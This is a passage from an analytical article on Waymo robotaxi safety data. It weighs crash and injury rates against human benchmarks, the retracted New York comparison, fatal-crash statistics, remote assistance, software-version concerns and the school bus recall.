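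Kusano and colleagues objected that such comparisons count every minor contact involving a Waymo but only those human crashes serious enough for a police report. They are right, and correcting for this changes the result. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, people would probably have reported 22% of automated-vehicle crashes to the police. Applying that share to Cummings's 10 crashes per million miles leaves 2.2, the same as her figure for the average driver. Her human figure may also be too low. Kusano and colleagues give a national rate of 4.1 crashed vehicles per million miles on surface streets, so her 2.2 may count crashes instead of vehicles.

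Cummings's comparison of Waymo with ride-hail drivers is more reliable, because the crash reports for both include many minor crashes. Her figures put Waymo's crash rate almost 30% below that of ride-hail drivers. Counting minor crashes probably also explains much of why ride-hail drivers looked so dangerous compared with the average driver, a result that puzzled Cummings.

Cummings considered the crash rates too uncertain to settle the question, so she examined what caused the crashes. In nearly half of the more than 200 crashes she studied, another vehicle had hit the robotaxi from behind, about twice the share for human drivers. She blames much of this on phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for something that isn't there. Phantom braking is a defect, and federal investigators were looking into it at Zoox. But rear-end crashes can make up a larger share of all crashes without happening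 more often per mile, and the IIHS study found no sign of an increase for Waymo.

### The retracted New York analysis

In July 2026, a transportation research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans published a comparison of Waymo's cars with New York's professional drivers. The researchers found that Waymo's cars across the country had crashes causing death or serious injury 1.5 times as often per mile as the city's for-hire vehicles (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). Kelly McGuinness, who co-wrote the comparison, called Waymo's safety claims "thin because they just haven't driven enough". Waymo questioned the researchers' definition of a serious injury, and warned against using its record in one place to predict its safety in another.

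McGuinness's objection applied even more strongly to her own report. The report relied on three Waymo crashes in about 220 million miles since 2020 and 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion miles in 2025, according to City Journal, which ran an opinion piece against the report. At the for-hire rate, Waymo would have had about two crashes. If the two fleets were equally safe, chance alone would produce a result at least this bad for Waymo about a third of the time.

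The report's own 95% confidence intervals were another reason for caution. The for-hire interval, 0.005 to 0.015 crashes per million miles, lies entirely within Waymo's, 0.003 to 0.040. The report conceded that it couldn't rule out a comparable rate, yet it called Waymo's rate "significantly higher". Miller (2026) quotes that passage in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* and points out that one of the three crashes involved an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. A speeding Tesla hit another waiting car, which then bumped the Waymo.

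The other problem was that "serious injury" meant different things for different drivers, which more miles would not have fixed. For New York traffic as a whole, the researchers applied a broad definition, which included concussions and fractures, to police records. For the for-hire fleet, they used the taxi regulator's category of critical injury, which covers only injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term impairment.

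City Journal showed the effect by comparing each group's total with its fatal crashes. Across all New York vehicles, there were 3,188 crashes with a death or serious injury, and 252 of them were fatal, a ratio of about 13 to 1. For-hire vehicles had 16 such crashes, and 15 were fatal. It is much more likely that the for-hire count left out most serious injuries than that professional drivers almost never seriously injure anyone without killing someone. Waymo's three crashes came from a category that includes serious injuries.

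If for-hire drivers had the citywide ratio, they would have had about 190 such crashes, and Waymo's rate would be about one-eighth of theirs. The definition could therefore easily reverse the result, though the eightfold advantage is not a finding either, because that ratio is only an assumption.

The researchers retracted the safety analysis in Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, citing discrepancies in the city's data on serious and fatal for-hire crashes and in how city agencies define such crashes. The report's page now describes Waymo's early record as "encouraging" but still calls for a comparison with for-hire drivers, who it says are safer than everyday drivers.

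The request is reasonable, but the evidence that these drivers are safer is weak. According to Nessen, the report rated them 14 times safer than the typical driver. That figure is inconsistent with the report's own data on injury crashes. City Journal notes that in those data, Uber and Lyft drivers had a slightly higher rate than other New Yorkers, and yellow cab drivers had an even higher rate. In Cummings's figures, ride-hail drivers looked several times more dangerous than average. Differences in record-keeping probably explain both the 14-fold gap and the one in Cummings's figures better than differences in driving do.

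In the New York report, Waymo also had 67% fewer injury crashes per million miles than the for-hire fleet (0.71 against 2.15). The retraction covers the whole comparison, although the reasons given concern only serious and fatal crashes. Even so, the injury result is weak evidence in Waymo's favour, because Waymo did that driving in other cities.

Open Plans wants New York to require a comparison with professional drivers before it licenses robotaxis. The city would first have to publish crash data for taxis and ride-hail cars using the same definitions it uses for other drivers. Robotaxi companies would also have to release more data. Chen and Shladover complained that Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Lyft had asked California's regulator to redact most of what they submitted.

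### Cars with nobody inside

A robotaxi usually carries fewer people than a human-driven car, whichever drivers serve as the benchmark. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that he would expect robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to their occupants as regular taxis. If both carry one passenger half the time and none the other half, the robotaxi averages 0.5 occupants and the taxi averages 1.5, because the taxi always has a driver.

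Empty seats explain some of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, because a car carrying fewer people has fewer occupants to injure. They can't explain the reductions in pedestrian injuries or airbag deployments, which don't depend on how many people are in the car. Waymo counts a crash if it injures anyone involved, including people outside the car, and it reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself are 95% rarer than the human benchmark.

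Empty miles also matter because passengers get nothing from them. City Journal cites a figure of 42% for the share of Waymo's miles that are empty, compared with 33% for Uber and Lyft in New York. At 42%, Waymo drives about 1.7 miles for every mile it carries someone. An 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile compared with people driving themselves would then be a reduction of about 69% per mile of useful travel. The adjustment is much smaller when the comparison is with ride-hail drivers, who also drive empty.

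Extra driving could in principle cancel the benefit. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced, including miles from trips that people would otherwise have made by train or on foot. Waymo wrongly puts the threshold at an increase of over 80% in total driving.

### Help from remote staff

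Driverless cars also have human help. A Waymo in an unusual situation can send a request to a person elsewhere for more information about its surroundings. Cummings, quoted by Zipper, argues that a company can't call its car safe without giving information on "the nature of human babysitting". She has also suggested that remote staff may have played a role when many Waymos stopped in San Francisco intersections during a power cut in December 2025.

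Waymo replies that remote assistance has always been part of the design and has helped it expand safely. It also cites an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German safety certification company, which found that the remote assistance programme followed industry best practice. Such an audit can't show how many crashes the cars would have had without remote assistance.

In January 2026, Zipper reported that the full extent of these interventions was unknown. He cited the journalist Junko Yoshida, who had found no information on how many cars each remote worker supports, how Waymo hires them or how much delay it allows in the connection. Zipper also wrote that remote staff occasionally take the controls, while Waymo says they provide information instead.

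It doesn't matter to someone crossing the street whether software or staff made the car's good decisions, so the crash rate correctly measures the two together. It doesn't measure the software alone. Kusano and colleagues left out miles with a safety driver because they couldn't separate the driver's contribution from the software's. Remote staff pose a milder version of the same problem, since many crashes develop too quickly for them to prevent remotely. Their contribution would matter more if the fleet grew faster than the staff, because each worker would then have more cars to help than when Waymo built up its record.

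## Fatal crashes, and whether past miles predict future ones

Waymo and its critics agree that Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Trent Victor, the company's director of safety research, told Zipper that there was "not yet sufficient mileage to make statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone". Waymo still gives that reason on its data page for not publishing a separate result on deaths. The two sides disagree about what the few known deaths mean and whether the much better evidence on injuries can substitute for evidence on deaths.

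### The known fatal crashes

By late 2025, people had died in two crashes involving driverless Waymos. The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a traffic light and killed a passenger in one of them. An empty Waymo was among the seven vehicles in the crash. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists this as the first fatal crash involving a car with no human driver. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety driver.

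The second crash also happened in Tempe, at about 1:30 a.m. on September 14, 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) quotes Waymo's account that its car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. According to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, another car then passed the empty Waymo on the left, struck the motorcyclist and drove away.

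A third death followed in Dallas on August 7, 2026. Police said a car hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Waymo's serious-injury-or-worse category includes fatal crashes, so its published count for that category is an upper limit on fatal crashes. Through June 2026, Waymo had three such crashes over 271.3 million rider-only miles, one in Phoenix and two in the San Francisco Bay Area. Unless Waymo was still missing a police report, two or three of its crashes over that distance were fatal. The Dallas crash happened later, in a city that Waymo's results don't yet cover.

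Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in June, and FutureSearch estimated about 6 million a week for late November. The total by the end of November was therefore probably around 380 million miles, with at least three fatal crashes.

### Two crashes in 127 million miles

When Zipper published his article in January 2026, Waymo's published total was 127 million miles. He cited Matthew Raifman, a senior researcher at UC Berkeley, who divided that total by the two fatal crashes and got one fatal crash per 64 million miles. American drivers average about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo's record looked worse. Raifman called this kind of calculation "the most accurate measure of safety that we have".

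The journalist Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that the two figures measure different things. Zipper's article compared Waymo's involvements in fatal crashes with deaths for human drivers. Each car in a fatal crash counts as one involvement, whoever was at fault. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles, then collide and kill one person, they have driven 200,000 miles per death but only 100,000 miles per involvement. Piper calculated that human drivers have one involvement per 56 million miles, which makes Waymo's rate about 12% lower than theirs.

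Piper also accused Zipper of getting the human death rate wrong, and the version she read did give an incorrect figure of 123 million miles per death. Bloomberg corrected it on January 20. Waymo's rate appeared to be almost twice the human rate before the correction and about a quarter higher after it. The corrected article still compared involvements with deaths, so that part of her criticism still applies.

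Neither calculation supports a conclusion about whether Waymo or human drivers are safer. The 95% confidence interval for two events in 127 million miles runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, which includes Piper's human rate of 1.8. One more fatal crash would have put Waymo's rate above the human rate in her comparison, and one fewer would have put it below the human rate in Raifman's. Piper acknowledged that so few deaths are weak evidence, and based her case on injuries and airbag deployments instead.

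Her rate for human drivers also covers the whole country. Liu objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and Piper answered that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average. San Francisco does have more crashes per mile, but slower traffic makes each crash less likely to kill, so its fatal-crash rate could still be lower than the national rate. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to use them once it has driven enough miles.

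Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* avoids the mismatch in another way, by dividing each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. Waymo gets a third of a death for Tempe and a seventh for San Francisco, or 0.47 in total. If every vehicle in the country were counted this way, the shares would add up to the number of people killed, so Waymo's total divided by its miles can be compared with the national rate of deaths per mile.

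| How to count | Waymo, 127 million miles | Human drivers, same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Raifman (two different measures) | 2 fatal crashes | 1.6 deaths |
| Piper (fatal-crash involvements) | 2 | 2.3 |
| Koopman (shares of deaths) | 0.47 | 1.6 |

Koopman described Waymo's 0.47 as roughly comparable to a human figure of 0.63 to 0.7, but he made a mistake. He assumed one fatal crash per 100 million miles and calculated a 63% chance of at least one over that distance (1 − e^(−1)), when the expected number is 1. With that correction, his method implies about 70% fewer deaths for Waymo than for human drivers over 127 million miles, which is considerably better than he said.

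That result is still very uncertain because it comes from the same two crashes. Dividing the deaths also counts only a third of each death against a robotaxi that causes a three-car crash, as Koopman acknowledges. Waymo objects that the method gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles.

The newer mileage is more favorable to Waymo. At Piper's human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 4.8 fatal-crash involvements in 271 million miles, compared with the two or three they had. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer 14% of the time, and three or fewer 29% of the time. If three is the right count for 380 million miles, the chance of three or fewer falls to about 9%.

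### Should blameless crashes count?

Nobody has shown that a Waymo caused any of these deaths, and some of the company's supporters want to count only crashes in which the robotaxi was at fault. Koopman objects mainly because a car can be dangerous without being at fault. If a robotaxi brakes harder than people expect, other drivers may run into it twice as often, and its passengers would be twice as likely to get hurt even though the other drivers were legally at fault. Counting only at-fault crashes also gives a company less reason to teach its cars to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

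Fault is hard to establish, too. Koopman describes a crash in which a robotaxi turned in front of a speeding car, injuring one person in each vehicle. The company blamed the other driver, though the turn was a mistake. Companies hold most of the evidence, court cases take years, and the public may never learn who was responsible if a case settles. Koopman would accept a separate at-fault rate if independent reviewers assigned the blame openly. Independent review matters in cases like the Tempe crash, where the public description of how the Waymo was driving just before the motorcyclist hit it comes from Waymo.

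If blameless crashes are left out of the self-driving count, they must also be left out of the human benchmark. A reader commenting on Koopman's article assumed that human drivers are blameless in half of the fatal crashes they are involved in. On that assumption, human drivers would average about 1.1 at-fault fatal crashes in 127 million miles, and they would have none about a third of the time. Even a self-driving record with no at-fault fatal crashes over that distance would therefore have been weak evidence that the cars are safer.

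### How many more miles?

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman used the zero-failure formula to estimate that Waymo needed to drive 300 million miles without a death to show it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo was then providing about 50,000 rides a week. At five to seven miles a ride, that would have taken 17 to 23 years, which he rounded to 20. At more than 4 million miles a week, the same distance takes less than 18 months.

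Waymo's cars have probably now driven more than 300 million miles and have been involved in three fatal crashes. With three, Waymo would need about 430 million miles to show at 95% confidence that its rate is below Piper's human rate. It could reach that total in early 2027 if its cars are in no more fatal crashes. A fourth fatal crash would delay the result by about three months at the current pace, and the delay would be longer if the human rate on Waymo's streets is lower than Piper's.

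Koopman more recently estimated that clear comparisons would take about 2 billion miles. This figure is more realistic for planning because it doesn't assume the fleet will have no deaths. It is also close to the 1.8 billion miles that a fleet with half the human death rate would need for 80% statistical power. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 2 billion in a little over five years.

### Do fewer injuries mean fewer deaths?

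Piper argues that we don't need to wait for data on deaths, because researchers studying a very rare outcome normally use a more common one instead. Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes that seriously injure people, set off airbags or hurt pedestrians than human drivers do. It would be strange if a fleet avoided nearly all of those crashes and still killed as many people as human drivers.

Deaths could also plausibly fall because, as Waymo points out, its software doesn't speed, drink or get distracted, and these are among the leading causes of fatal crashes. In a simulation study, the company reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a study can show whether the software avoids mistakes that people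 make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

The argument is convincing that deaths have fallen, but they may not have fallen by the same 95% as crashes that cause serious injury or death. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about 58 of those crashes and, at Piper's rate, about 4.8 fatal-crash involvements, so roughly one in twelve would have been fatal. Waymo had only three crashes that caused serious injury or death, and at least two of them appear to have been fatal. If the human ratio applied, the chance of at least two of the three being fatal would be about 2%.

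Three crashes are too few to establish a different ratio, and missing police reports could have hidden some serious injuries. But there is good reason to expect the ratio to change, because once software avoids the usual human mistakes, other people will cause a larger share of the remaining crashes, and a car waiting at a red light can do little about a speeding driver. If the self-driving cars were involved in two fatal crashes, the best estimate from fatal crashes alone is about 59% fewer involvements, with an interval from 95% fewer to 49% more.

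The ratio of deaths to injuries could also change as the service does. Liu suggested that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier because passengers might not wear seat belts. Waymo requires them, and injuries to unbelted passengers would already appear in its results, so this is a minor concern for the existing record. Higher speeds are a bigger concern, since a fleet could have few crashes on freeways and still have more deaths if those crashes were severe. A rare software fault could also kill someone without noticeably changing the injury rate. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after failing to respond properly to a situation that few cars ever encounter.

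### Old miles and new software

Past results help predict future safety only if the cars continue to drive at least as well. Waymo drove its 271 million miles with many versions of its software, and a bad update could make the cars much more dangerous overnight. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety data after each major update. Liu also questioned whether a record spanning versions 1.0 to 3.0 can fairly be compared with that of human drivers.

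Waymo replies that it tests every major update on roads and in simulation before release. It combines miles from different software versions because separating them would reduce statistical power, and it notes that most of the miles are recent. Studies of automatic emergency braking also combine data from different manufacturers' systems.

That comparison supports using the combined record to measure what Waymo's cars have done so far, but it doesn't resolve Koopman's concern about the next version. Counting each version's miles separately would be a serious statistical problem only for deaths, because with a new version every few months, none would drive enough miles. Injury crashes are more frequent. In 4 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 by Waymo's benchmark, while Waymo's cars would have about three at their current rate. If the whole fleet switched to a new version, a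 week of driving would usually be enough to show that its injury rate was still below the human one, so Waymo could publish injury results for each major version.

A rough check of the published figures also shows no sign that the cars have become worse. An example on Waymo's page gives 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in the first 71.1 million miles. The latest results imply about 80 in 271.3 million miles, so about 46 happened in the next 200 million. The rate fell by about half, from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, while the human benchmark hardly changed. The mix of cities did change, so software may not explain the whole improvement. Still, combining old and new miles makes the current cars look worse than they are, if anything.

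Past miles are harder to apply to freeways because most of them were driven on city streets. Waymo's record on those streets shows that its software can detect and avoid other road users, which should help on freeways too, but it can't provide a freeway crash rate. Freeway driving can also expose more specific faults. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled the cars in June after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

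### The school bus recall

Self-driving cars can also have a low crash rate despite a specific fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymos were driving past such buses. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

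Waymo filed a recall covering more than 3,000 cars that December and said it had finished updating their software on November 17. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

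Waymo has driven more miles since the update than in all the years before it, so most of the incidents could have happened after the update even if it made them less frequent. But a successful fix should have left very few incidents, so the later ones are a reason to doubt that Waymo's release testing reliably catches this kind of fault. They don't show how often the cars still make the mistake.

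None of this would appear in the crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Human drivers also pass stopped buses. To compare them with Waymo, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that a lower average crash rate is necessary but not enough to call a system safe. He imagines that self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all the victims are children in school crosswalks, killed by speeding cars that ran red lights. He doesn't expect this to happen, but if it did, he thinks people would reasonably object to the pattern even though 30,000 fewer people died. He would therefore also require that the cars obey traffic laws,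 have no unresolved safety defects and don't shift risk onto a particular group.

One reader asked whether a few dangerous failures might be worth accepting if robotaxis greatly reduced deaths overall. Koopman replied that society will judge robotaxis incident by incident, even if that isn't the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds. Koopman may be right about how people will react, but the overall number of deaths matters no less to the people whose lives the cars would save. Waymo also assesses whether its cars are safe enough to release separately from whether they crash less than human drivers. Its 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes is strong evidence that it isn't shifting risk onto pedestrians in general, but the published results don't include separate figures for children, whom the school bus fault puts at risk.
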